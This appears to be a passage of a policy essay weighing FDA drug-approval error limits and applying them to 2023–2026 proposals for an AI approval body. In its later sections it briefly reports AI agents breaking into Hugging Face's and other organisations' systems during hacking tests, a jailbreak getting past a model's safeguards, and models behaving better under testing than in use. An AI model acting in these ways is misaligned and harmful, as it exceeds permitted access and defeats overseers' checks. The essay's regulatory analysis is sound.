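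The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), replaces the single figures with ranges. The best limit is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The original figure for pancreatic cancer is just above the later range, and the one for prostate cancer is at the bottom of its range.

### How much depends on the assumptions

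The results depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. If that chance is 60% instead of 50%, the best limit for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. At 35%, which is closer to the record of cancer drugs in final trials, the same formulas give a limit of about 14%.

A bigger problem is how Montazerhodjat and Lo value a good drug. They count a wrongful refusal as harming each patient by the full severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured everyone. Yet their trials are designed to detect a small improvement, equal to one eighth of the standard deviation among patients. If a good drug removed only a tenth of the burden, their formulas would give a best limit of about 3.5% for pancreatic cancer and 0.1% for prostate cancer. The usual limit would then be nearly right for pancreatic cancer and much too lax for prostate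 cancer.

Measuring the benefit in months of life restores most of the original result for the deadliest cancers. Suppose that 35% of drugs work, that an effective one gives patients with advanced pancreatic cancer five more months, and that a useless one shortens their lives by two months and makes them feel worse. The best limit is then about 27%. For advanced prostate cancer it is above 20%, but for early prostate cancer it is below 2%, so a single limit can be too strict for one stage of a disease and too loose for another.

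Deadlier diseases with fewer treatments therefore justify looser limits under a wide range of assumptions, but the exact percentages change with those assumptions. The 27.9% figure is not a finding about the right rule for pancreatic cancer, although critics of the FDA often quote it as one.

### What Tabarrok would add

The economist Alex Tabarrok, a long-standing critic of the FDA, welcomed Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 study but thought it understated the harm of strictness. In *A Deadly Caution* (FEE, 2015), he objected that the study treats the supply of new drugs as fixed. Larger trials cost more, so firms develop fewer drugs. A wrongful refusal loses the drug and discourages the next firm from investing, whereas a wrongful approval at least rewards research.

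He also objects that their model ends with the trial. Like other critics, he expects doctors and researchers to correct a wrongful approval but hardly ever a wrongful refusal. If so, a wrongful approval does harm for a few years while a wrongful refusal does harm indefinitely, which would justify a looser limit.

Wrongful approvals can be slow to correct, though, as with Vioxx, and refusals aren't always final, as the melanoma drug RP1 shows. The calculation should include the time before correction, which must be estimated from evidence. If doctors took ten years to discover that a drug was toxic, a wrongful approval would do five times as much harm as if they took two.

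Tabarrok's last point is that a disease that is mild on average severely disables some patients, who would accept more risk than the average patient. He would rather have the FDA publish its judgment of each drug and leave the choice to patients and doctors. That depends on doctors choosing well without a regulator. Tabarrok believes the record of off-label prescribing shows that they do, but he concedes that this is debatable, and the survey that found little or no scientific support for most off-label uses is evidence against it.

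### A limit that accounts for firms' incentives

Rewards for research are useful only if the research is worth doing. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) considers a firm that pays for a trial and earns money if the drug is approved. If the approval rule is loose enough, the firm can profit from testing a drug it knows is useless.

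Suppose a final trial costs $50 million and an approved drug brings in $1 billion. With a limit of 27.9%, testing a useless drug would bring in $279 million on average, for a profit of $229 million. Firms would not run out of candidates, because they abandon an estimated 30,000 compounds for every drug that reaches its final trials. The assumption that half of all tested drugs work would soon be false. To make testing useless drugs unprofitable, the limit has to be lower than the cost of the trial divided by the revenue from approval, which is 5% in this example.

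Below that point, the firm's willingness to pay for a trial is itself evidence about the drug. A firm that expects to get its $50 million back must think it has at least a 5% chance of earning the $1 billion. If the limit is 1.25%, luck with a useless drug can supply at most 1.25 points of those 5. So no more than a quarter of the approved drugs can be useless, and the regulator can work this out without asking the firm what it believes. In general:

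share of approved drugs that are useless ≤ limit × revenue / cost of trial

The same bound holds even if the firms' beliefs are inaccurate, as long as the firms do not lose money on their trials overall. Drug companies as a group plainly make money.

Bates and colleagues applied the formula to two simplified versions of the FDA's practice. One requires two successful trials at the usual significance level. The other requires a single trial with a result that a useless drug would produce at most 0.5% of the time. That threshold matches what researchers found for drugs approved on one trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding drugs for cancer and rare diseases.

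| Revenue if approved | Useless share after two trials | Useless share after one strict trial | Limit that keeps the share to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | At most 1.25% | At most 10% | 1.25% |
| $10 billion | At most 12.5% | No guarantee | 0.125% |
| $100 billion | No guarantee | No guarantee | 0.0125% |

Bates and colleagues conclude that the two-trial rule is too strict for typical drugs and that both rules are too lax for the most profitable ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo also find the same agency too strict in some cases and too lax in others, but in their analysis the error depends on the severity of the disease rather than the drug's revenue.

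The two approaches can conflict. Firms can often charge high prices for a drug that treats a deadly disease with no alternatives, so the severity of the disease is a reason to loosen the limit while the revenue is a reason to tighten it. Insurers could reduce this conflict by paying little for such a drug until a later trial confirmed that it worked. Patients could still have it early, and firms would have less reason to gamble on useless drugs.

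The formula assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a good one, which is too pessimistic. Insurers may refuse to pay for a useless drug, as Medicare did with aducanumab, and patients may sue. The 25% target also needs its own justification, because Bates and colleagues' method can limit the number of wrongful approvals but can't show how many society should accept. They choose 25% because they think, citing Isakov and colleagues, that refusing a good drug usually does more harm than approving a useless one.

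### Evidence from devices

These models make assumptions about how firms and doctors respond to rules. Medical devices provide some direct evidence, because Europe and the United States have long required different amounts of testing for the same products.

In a 2020 study in the American Economic Review, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town examined coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. American regulators required more clinical testing than European ones did, so new stents usually reached European patients first. More testing delays a stent and raises the cost of introducing it, but it also shows doctors how good the stent is. Grennan and Town compared how doctors' use of stents changed over time in the US and Europe, and the patterns suggest that doctors learned something valuable from the American trials.

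They then modeled the market to estimate how much testing would produce the greatest total benefit to patients and firms. They could not distinguish American policy from the best policy, and they found that Europe would gain from more testing. This is among the strongest evidence against the claim that American regulators are too strict in general, because the estimate includes the losses from delay and from products that never enter the market. However, it covers only stents, which were improving quickly and had a large market. Grennan and Town also found that closer monitoring after sale could bring further gains, which partly supports Tabarrok.

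The economist Parker Rogers reached a more critical conclusion in *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of device types that the FDA had moved into less strictly regulated classes. He compared them with similar types whose rules had not changed. After deregulation, firms produced more new technology of better quality, and more firms entered the market, especially small and inexperienced ones. Prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Rates of serious injury and death from faulty devices did not measurably rise, and for some types they fell.

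Rogers suggests that lawsuits explain the improvement in safety. Full FDA approval protects a device maker from many claims in American state courts. Firms that no longer need full approval also lose this protection, so they have more reason to prevent injuries. If he is right, part of the apparent benefit of lighter regulation comes from firms' greater exposure to lawsuits.

The two studies are compatible because the FDA deregulates device types it already understands from years of experience, whereas Grennan and Town studied products whose quality doctors were still learning about. Together they suggest an agency should test new kinds of product thoroughly and relax its rules as experience accumulates. Rogers's results also suggest that the FDA waited too long with the devices he studied, since earlier deregulation could apparently have allowed more innovation without reducing safety.

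### Mulligan on generics and vaccines

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) applied Peltzman's approach to two recent changes. The first was the 2017 renewal of the law on user fees for generic drugs, the cheaper copies that other firms may sell once a patent expires. Barriers to making generics fell, more firms entered, and prices dropped.

Cheaper copies also reduce the reward for inventing the original. Offsetting Behaviour's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), an economist's blog post on the paper, explains that the first generic may leave society worse off, because it takes sales from the inventor but hardly lowers the price. Later generics lower the price much further, which benefits patients. Mulligan estimates that the gains from competition outweighed the loss of innovation, especially after 2016. The estimate is good evidence that the FDA had been holding back useful competition, but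 it is little help in deciding how strictly to judge a new drug, because generics contain ingredients that doctors already know.

Mulligan's second case was the Covid vaccines of 2020. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, he calculates that even with accelerated approval, a half-year delay cost the United States about a trillion dollars. The cost was so large because the vaccines affected the whole economy as well as the people who took them.

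The trillion-dollar figure, if used to estimate what the FDA's caution cost, has the same weakness as most counts of the invisible graveyard. In the summer of 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. Merck and CureVac later gave up on candidates that proved too weak, and some people would have received those if the FDA had approved every candidate early. The figure is better evidence for running trials faster. With a trillion dollars at stake, it was clearly worthwhile to spend billions on larger trials and on factories that might never be needed.

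Mulligan also identifies a harm that earlier studies had mostly missed. People who can't get a new product turn to substitutes that may be unsafe or useless and that the FDA does not control, as many did during the pandemic before the vaccines arrived. A trial compares a drug with a placebo or an accepted treatment, but the real alternative for some patients is an untested remedy. An agency that ignored this would underestimate the harm of delay.

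### The draft guidance of January 2026

For a decade after Montazerhodjat and Lo's study, the FDA had no general guidance that would let a firm use such a calculation in a drug trial. On 12 January 2026 it released a draft, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). A firm could combine a starting probability, based on earlier evidence, with its trial results, and define success as a high enough probability that the drug's benefit exceeds some minimum:

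Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

Here *d* is the drug's true effect, *a* is the smallest effect worth having, and *c* is the required probability.

The draft describes three ways to choose these numbers. A firm can set them so that a useless drug still passes at most 2.5% of the time, which changes the mathematics but leaves the rule just as strict. It can use the probability directly, for example by asking whether a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough in the circumstances. Or it can choose the rule that minimises the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug and from refusing an effective one, given how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed essentially this third method.

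Like a rule-out standard, a 2% ceiling on the chance of error implies a loss ratio, here 49. That ratio could be right for a new headache pill, but hardly for a pancreatic cancer drug.

The draft leaves the FDA with considerable control. A firm needs the agency's agreement before it abandons the 2.5% limit, as Ji (2026) points out in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*. The firm must also fix its starting probability in advance and justify it, which matters because firms will naturally prefer an optimistic one. The draft also allows a sceptical starting probability, for instance when several similar drugs have already failed.

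Firms had used parts of this approach before. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after an analysis that combined its final trial with an earlier one. Researchers have also combined results from adults and children in diabetes trials. Borrowing evidence in this way is different from allowing more wrongful approvals for a deadlier disease. The draft gives no example of a firm that set its limit by minimising expected loss.

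Some statisticians think the FDA should go further. Ji reports that Frank Harrell objects to tying a Bayesian analysis to the old false-positive limit, which he argues causes confusion. The limit caps how often useless drugs would pass, but a doctor wants to know how likely it is that this drug works, given the results.

The FDA marked the document "Not for Implementation" and invited comments for 60 days. Such drafts often take a year or more to become final, and even a final version would not bind the agency or firms. The draft gives no values for the two losses, so each firm would have to negotiate them with the same officials who, critics say, fear blame.

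### What the calculation needs

To calculate a limit, an agency must measure the harms. For common diseases it has counts of deaths and disability, though these are averages that hide large differences between patients. The harm from a new drug is harder to measure. Montazerhodjat and Lo set this harm at 0.07 for every drug and suggested using evidence from each drug's early trials instead.

The agency also needs comparable cases to estimate the starting probability. Hundreds of earlier trials show how often drugs of various kinds succeed, and the FDA also sees confidential results from competing firms. Montazerhodjat and Lo think this puts the FDA in the best position to estimate a new drug's chances. Grennan and Town could likewise estimate the best amount of testing because doctors had used many stents in many hospitals.

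Data alone can't settle the loss ratio. Patients with a fatal disease, healthy voters and a drug company's shareholders would all choose different values. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a committee of patients, perhaps joined by carers, doctors, executives and policymakers, should estimate the harm of each error, while FDA officials keep the final decision. Companies could try to influence the committee, especially if they fund the patient groups on it. But a published ratio would let outsiders check whether a refusal followed from the agreed values or from an official's caution, and an official who had applied it could point to it if something went wrong.

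A body that judges a danger nobody has yet experienced may have no agreed loss ratio. Two careful people might put it at 9 and at 999, so the first would raise the alarm when the probability of harm passed 10% and the second when it passed 0.1%. The body would also have no earlier cases to show whether either of them could estimate the probability that finely.

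## 2023 to 2026: proposals for an AI approval body and the first government holds on models

In May 2023, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on how to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), speakers proposed copying two agencies often accused of excessive caution. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with a senator that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a "great analogy" for the regulation he wanted. Gary Marcus, a researcher and industry critic, preferred licensing like the FDA's. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, replied that these were great models for anyone who wanted to "kill off new technologies". It blamed the NRC for nearly destroying nuclear power and the FDA for delays that caused more deaths than hasty approvals would, though the evidence for both charges is weaker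 than the article implied.

Two other issues raised at the hearing led to disputes later. Christina Montgomery of IBM pointed out that existing law covered many of the harms under discussion. For example, patients could sue a company whose medical AI gave bad advice. Only a few companies could afford to build the most powerful models, which Altman thought was an advantage because an agency would have few firms to watch. Marcus worried that those firms would capture the agency and use its rules to keep out smaller rivals.

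### What approval requires

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the FDA's system work and whether AI has the same features, which nobody at the hearing had to explain. Daniel Carpenter had by then studied the FDA for more than twenty years. He and Carson Ezell, both at Harvard, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report some test results but did not let officials veto a release based on them.

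The FDA's trial rules and its approval requirement strengthen each other. Drug companies follow the rules because they can't sell a drug without the trial results. They also test more than they would by choice, since the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. A company that will soon need approval for its next drug also has good reason to behave well with its current one. That incentive might be even stronger for AI developers, who replace their products much more often than drug companies do.

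Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let this system work for drugs, and find that AI meets them only in part:

| Condition | Drugs | The most advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A product that stays the same | A molecule does not change after approval | Further training or new software tools can change a model's risks |
| Firms that officials can identify | Each drug has a registered sponsor | A few large developers, though cheaper methods could add many more |
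| Harms that tests can measure | Decades of data on liver damage and other known dangers | No established signs of catastrophic risk |
| Tests that outsiders can see | Hospitals, statisticians and review boards take part | Developers disclose their testing unevenly |
| Development that is hard to hide | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers notice unapproved drugs | Large training runs need big data centres, but foreign or smaller projects may escape notice |

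Measurement is the most serious problem. A drug trial counts how often something bad happens to thousands of similar patients. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, and the usual substitute is "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. These testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with the officials who ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis and did not test for a steep enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

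A drug that fails its trials endangers almost nobody, but thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it. An agency that only judged models before sale might therefore act too late, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a firm should also need permission for a large training run or for the data centre that houses the model. Supervising all that would take many more people than the government now has for the job. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands once it has given up its veto by approving a drug. A study of the drugs it approved in 2008 found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 research commitments.

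Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rules and the lack of well-defined risks to test for, but they don't think these are permanent. In 1906, federal law gave the government no veto over ordinary medicines, and the science of drug trials developed alongside the FDA's powers. Officials might likewise learn enough about AI from lighter rules, such as compulsory accident reporting, to make approval workable later. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harm might come before officials have learned enough. They also warn against adopting the strictest rule merely because AI could conceivably end the world.

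If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, neither officials nor their critics can show whether a refusal was justified or too cautious.

### The case for approval

*Certified Safe* is more hopeful about requiring approval for AI models. Few models would need checking, because training one costs more than $100 million. Developers know far more about their models than the public does, and a veto gives them a reason to share what they know. They already build models in a regular sequence of stages, so officials could add checks between stages without redesigning the process.

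Under this plan, any model that will use more than a set amount of computing power enters the system before training begins. The developer describes the model, forecasts how its abilities will grow, and shows that it has protected the model against theft. The regulator then authorises the training and monitors it. During training, the regulator and developer draw up a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy it and which precautions must continue after deployment.

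The plan copies much of the FAA's process. *Certified Safe* credits that process with limiting deaths in American commercial aviation to two between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The count omits the 346 people who died in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. It also ends before the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Flying is still extremely safe, but airlines, pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators share the credit with the officials who approve aircraft.

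The FAA's method appeals to a nervous official because it relies on an agreed list of requirements. The official can name the requirement that a refused model failed, or show that an approved model which later does harm passed them all. Engineers wrote the FAA's requirements after decades of crashes, but *Certified Safe* lists among its five main difficulties that nobody yet has a full set of requirements for a safe model, or reliable experiments for testing them.

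### "Just like an FDA drug"

The Trump administration opposed rules of this kind when it took office in 2025. It began to reconsider in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order to put such models through a process. He wanted firms to release them only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

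Critics of the FDA answered with arguments they had already made about drugs. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* retold the story of the beta blockers and the AIDS protests, and argued that officials fear blame for a bad drug but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting for a good one. It added that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while a model often lasts only 10 to 15 months before a better one replaces it. Because people use models for almost everything, a delay could slow medicine, computer security and the rest of the economy. It also argued that only large firms could afford the paperwork, and that compulsory approval might violate the First Amendment because models produce speech. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon distanced the president from Hassett's remark by promising to empower "America's great innovators,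 not bureaucracy".

The short life of a model is a strong argument against a long review, because the model could be out of date before anyone was allowed to use it. It is a weaker argument against a one-month review. If developers kept working on the next model in the meantime, the public would always be about a month behind. People would wait a month for each new model's improvements, but they could still use the old model. A patient with no other treatment loses much more from a delayed drug. The total loss from delaying a model could still be large if millions of people would use it.

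The phrase "proven safe" is a better target for criticism, and Out of Control rightly asks what safety means, who would define it and how long the proof would take. Hassett's standard was also stricter than the FDA's. The agency approves drugs it knows will seriously harm some patients if the benefits are greater. Hardly any cancer drug could meet a rule-out standard like Hassett's, which sets no numerical threshold for risk and doesn't take benefits into account.

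### An order that ruled out licensing

By 20 May officials had drafted an order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that the draft put off deciding what to do if the government's checks found a problem with a model. Trump called off the signing the next day, a few hours before it was due to take place. Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he feared the order would reduce America's lead over China. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, cites the Washington Post as reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to the president shortly beforehand.

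Yet the draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. It would have given the government access to new models 90 days before launch. It assigned the testing to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, while civilian officials would help decide which models to test. Görgen considers this choice of tester a deeper break with the FDA than the cancelled ceremony. An intelligence service may well be best at judging whether a model can break into computers, but outsiders will have difficulty checking its judgment.

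Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the 90 days to "up to" 30 and kept the clause against licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a launch. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he understood the order to cover only models with a real leap in hacking ability.

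McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how officials would choose those models. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to create classified tests and set the level of ability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Reaching that level would lead only to a voluntary review. The three agencies would in effect be a threshold body, though without the independence that most proposals call for. Because the tests were secret, a developer could not know beforehand whether its model would reach the threshold, and outsiders could not judge whether the agencies had set it correctly.

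### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days later the government held back two models anyway, under a different law. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department directive that treated both models as controlled exports. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the directive, and that any foreign citizen would need an export licence to use either model, even inside the United States.

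The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government later explained that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses.

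Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the directive did not require it to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Americans therefore lost access to a model that the government had not forbidden them to use. Officials may not have intended such a broad restriction, but the order left Anthropic no time to build a narrower one.

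On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American companies and federal agencies that protect important infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government had approved its users. Anti-Abuse, a website that summarised the company's announcement, reports that Anthropic had trained a filter to detect the jailbreak. It blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests and passed them to a weaker model.

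Even a good filter can inconvenience many people for each attack it stops. If one programming request in 10,000 used the jailbreak and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would divert about 100 harmless requests for every attack. Those users receive a notice and a worse answer, which is a small loss, so the filter may still be worth using.

### Who paid, and who took the blame

Anthropic lost sales, and its foreign employees lost access. Its customers lost a tool they had begun to use, some of them in their own products. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly and reports the complaint that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the total losses.

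Most public complaints about the suspension were aimed at the government. Researchers signed open letters calling for the models' return, and on 18 June members of the House of Representatives from both parties demanded the legal justification for the directive, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and presented the release as a boost to American leadership. He had imposed the hold himself but evidently expected more credit for ending it than for keeping it. Unlike the victims in an invisible graveyard, the people who lost the model knew what they had lost and who had taken it away.

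It is much harder to judge whether the suspension was a wrongful restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that losing Fable 5 cost Anthropic and its users $100 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 18 days, and that the jailbreak could have led to a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage. The hold was then worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an attack by at least 3.6 percentage points. It could have done so if Fable 5 without its safeguards was far more dangerous than anything else on sale. If attackers could have got the same help from another public model, as Anthropic's reply suggests, the hold probably prevented very little. The government has not published the evidence needed to replace these invented figures with real estimates.

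The motive is also uncertain, because officials who disliked Anthropic might have been quicker to act against it than against a friendlier firm. The company was already in court against the administration. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A judge had suspended the label.

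The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners because of the model's advanced abilities. OpenAI complied but said that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Unlike the order to Anthropic, this was a request, but a request is hard to refuse when it comes from a government that has just shut down a competitor's model. It also leaves the firm with no formal decision to challenge in court.

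### Ball's argument about standards

Dean Ball had been an AI adviser in Trump's White House and was the main author of its AI Action Plan. In late June 2026, he argued in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the voluntary order had become a compulsory licensing system in practice. One major problem, he thought, was that nobody knew how to get a licence, including the officials who issued them. The government would therefore refuse any request to release a model as capable as Mythos until it had a standard that made it comfortable approving one.

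Ball was not a neutral observer. On 6 July he joined OpenAI to lead a new policy team, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* (2026), though the essay carries a notice that its views are not the company's. OpenAI was itself waiting to release GPT-5.6 widely. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a campaign group that opposes the administration's links with industry, lists him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a non-resident fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He still called the government's security concerns legitimate and thought Anthropic had been prudent to err on the side of caution with its first release of Fable 5.

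This is plausible given the incentives of the official who signs the approval. If there is no published standard to point to and the model later does harm, the official will seem to have guessed. European aviation officials were in the same position in April 2010, when airspace stayed closed until engine makers agreed on how much ash was safe.

The prediction soon proved too strong. The department approved Fable 5 within days of the essay, when neither side had explained what had changed. Officials can evidently approve a model without a published standard if the complaints are loud enough. But the next applicant can learn very little from such an approval, and a small developer with no allies in Congress might wait much longer than Anthropic did.

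Ball doubted that the government could write a good standard quickly. It had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its centre for testing AI, then dismissed him within days. Most of the centre's staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under orders to stop work. Models were also improving so fast that a standard issued in June might be irrelevant by September. Ball expected developers to learn more from cautious public use, which would show them where their safeguards were failing or too restrictive.

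Critics made that last argument earlier for monitoring drugs after sale, and it has the same limit here. It works only for failures that developers can see and correct. A company can tighten a filter overnight, much faster than the FDA can withdraw a drug, but it can't undo a theft that someone committed with the model the day before.

Ball argued that every week of delay is expensive for a developer because a model earns back much of its training cost in the few months before rivals match it. He feared that severe limits on sales would undermine the case for building new data centres and damage the many industries that supply them. This may be true of a system that confines every new model to a hundred companies, but it fits an 18-day suspension poorly.

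### What the summer's incidents changed

In the spring, the harm that worried officials was still hypothetical. They feared that a criminal or a foreign government might use a new model to attack a power company. In July, OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported.

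These incidents gave the case for restriction named victims, which it had lacked. Congress had strengthened the drug law in similar circumstances. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 act followed more than 100 deaths from one medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had tested for flavour but not toxicity. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and the political response was correspondingly milder. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. The investigation targeted the company because no official had been responsible for approving the test.

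That would change if an approval body existed. Its officials could expect Congress to ask why they had allowed a dangerous model to be trained or tested, as well as sold. Holding back a release would not protect them, because a model can do damage before release, as the agents at Hugging Face did in a test. An official who feared only this kind of blame would want control over what happens inside the laboratory. Carpenter and Ezell had suggested that such control might be necessary for safety alone.

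An official who held up an American model that autumn still risked the president's anger. Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On the 29th he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the companies can ignore without legal penalty.

### Four designs for a permanent body

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wants an agency modelled on the FAA. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has suggested a standards body with a 30-day review. The leading laboratories are planning a Standards Authority, and another proposal would give Australia its own regulator. These designs would expose their decision-makers to different kinds of blame.

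An agency like the FAA would have the clearest responsibility, and so the most to fear from an accident. It could protect its officials with requirements agreed in advance, if it is possible to write them. In September 2026 Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could give an agency some of the knowledge that Carpenter and Ezell found missing, though companies can abandon a voluntary commitment more easily than a legal requirement.

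The effect of a 30-day review depends on whether the developer may proceed if the body hasn't responded by the deadline. If so, the arrangement resembles American drug law before 1962, under which applications took effect automatically unless officials declared them incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. If the developer must wait for approval, the body would be in the FDA's position after 1992, when officials hurried some approvals to meet their deadlines. Thirty days is also very little time to discover a danger that nobody has anticipated.

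An authority set up by the laboratories would have the experts Ball found lacking in government. Its members would also want to release their own models, and each would have a commercial reason to be strict with the others. A disaster at one laboratory could lead to harsh laws for all of them, so they would have some reason to stop a reckless member. How much outsiders could trust the authority would depend largely on who chose its head and set its budget, two of the weak points the OECD found in other regulators.

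An Australian regulator would face a different choice, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. If it could keep a model out of the Australian market, it could wait and learn from other countries' experience, as American drug officials did during the drug lag. Australians would go without the model's benefits in the meantime, and businesses that saw foreign competitors using it would complain. But patients abroad who took a dangerous drug did not endanger Americans, whereas someone abroad could use a dangerous model to attack Australian computers, and keeping the model off the Australian market would do almost nothing to prevent that.

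## Whether an independent AI threshold body would fire too often

Suppose that an independent body must judge 40 AI models, four of which are past a danger threshold. It can choose between two tests. Test A catches 90% of the dangerous models and clears 85% of the others. Test B catches only 60% of the dangerous models but clears 99% of the others. The body could also restrict every model, or none. On average, the results would be:

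| Policy | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nothing | 4 | 0 | – |
| Use Test B | 1.6 | 0.36 | 13% |
| Use Test A | 0.4 | 5.4 | 60% |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 36 | 90% |

Test A prevents 1.2 of the misses that Test B would allow, but adds 5.04 false alarms. It is therefore the better test if a miss harms society more than 4.2 times as much as a false alarm, even though 60% of its alarms are false. Restricting everything would prevent another 0.4 misses but add 30.6 false alarms, so it makes sense only if a miss does more than 76.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

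If the true loss ratio is 10, the body should use Test A. But officials who give false alarms only a tenth of their proper weight will act as if the ratio were 100 and restrict everything. Officials who fear the developers might instead give missed dangers a third of their proper weight. They would then act as if the ratio were 3.3, choose Test B and miss four times as many dangerous models.

A weak test can also cause over-triggering, even if the body has no fear of blame. A model that Test A has cleared still has a 1.3% chance of being dangerous (an expected 0.4 of the 31 cleared models). If the rules require the body to restrict any model unless that chance is below 1%, it must restrict all 40, because passing Test A doesn't lower the chance enough. Restricting them all would be right with a loss ratio of 99, but not with a ratio of 10.

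The choice also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If only one of the 40 were past the threshold, Test A would be better only if a miss were more than 18.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Why officials might raise the alarm too readily

The benefits of a new model are spread thinly over many people. Out of Control lists reading medical scans, matching patients to clinical trials, detecting fraud and finding software flaws among the uses that a delay would hold up. Each hospital or business would lose a little, and most would never know what they had missed. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball cites Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of how technologies spread, who argues that an economy gains from a general-purpose technology only once many people use it. Ball adds that people discover what such a technology is for by using it. A delay would therefore also hold up the discovery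 of new uses, and people can't organise a protest over losing uses they don't know about.

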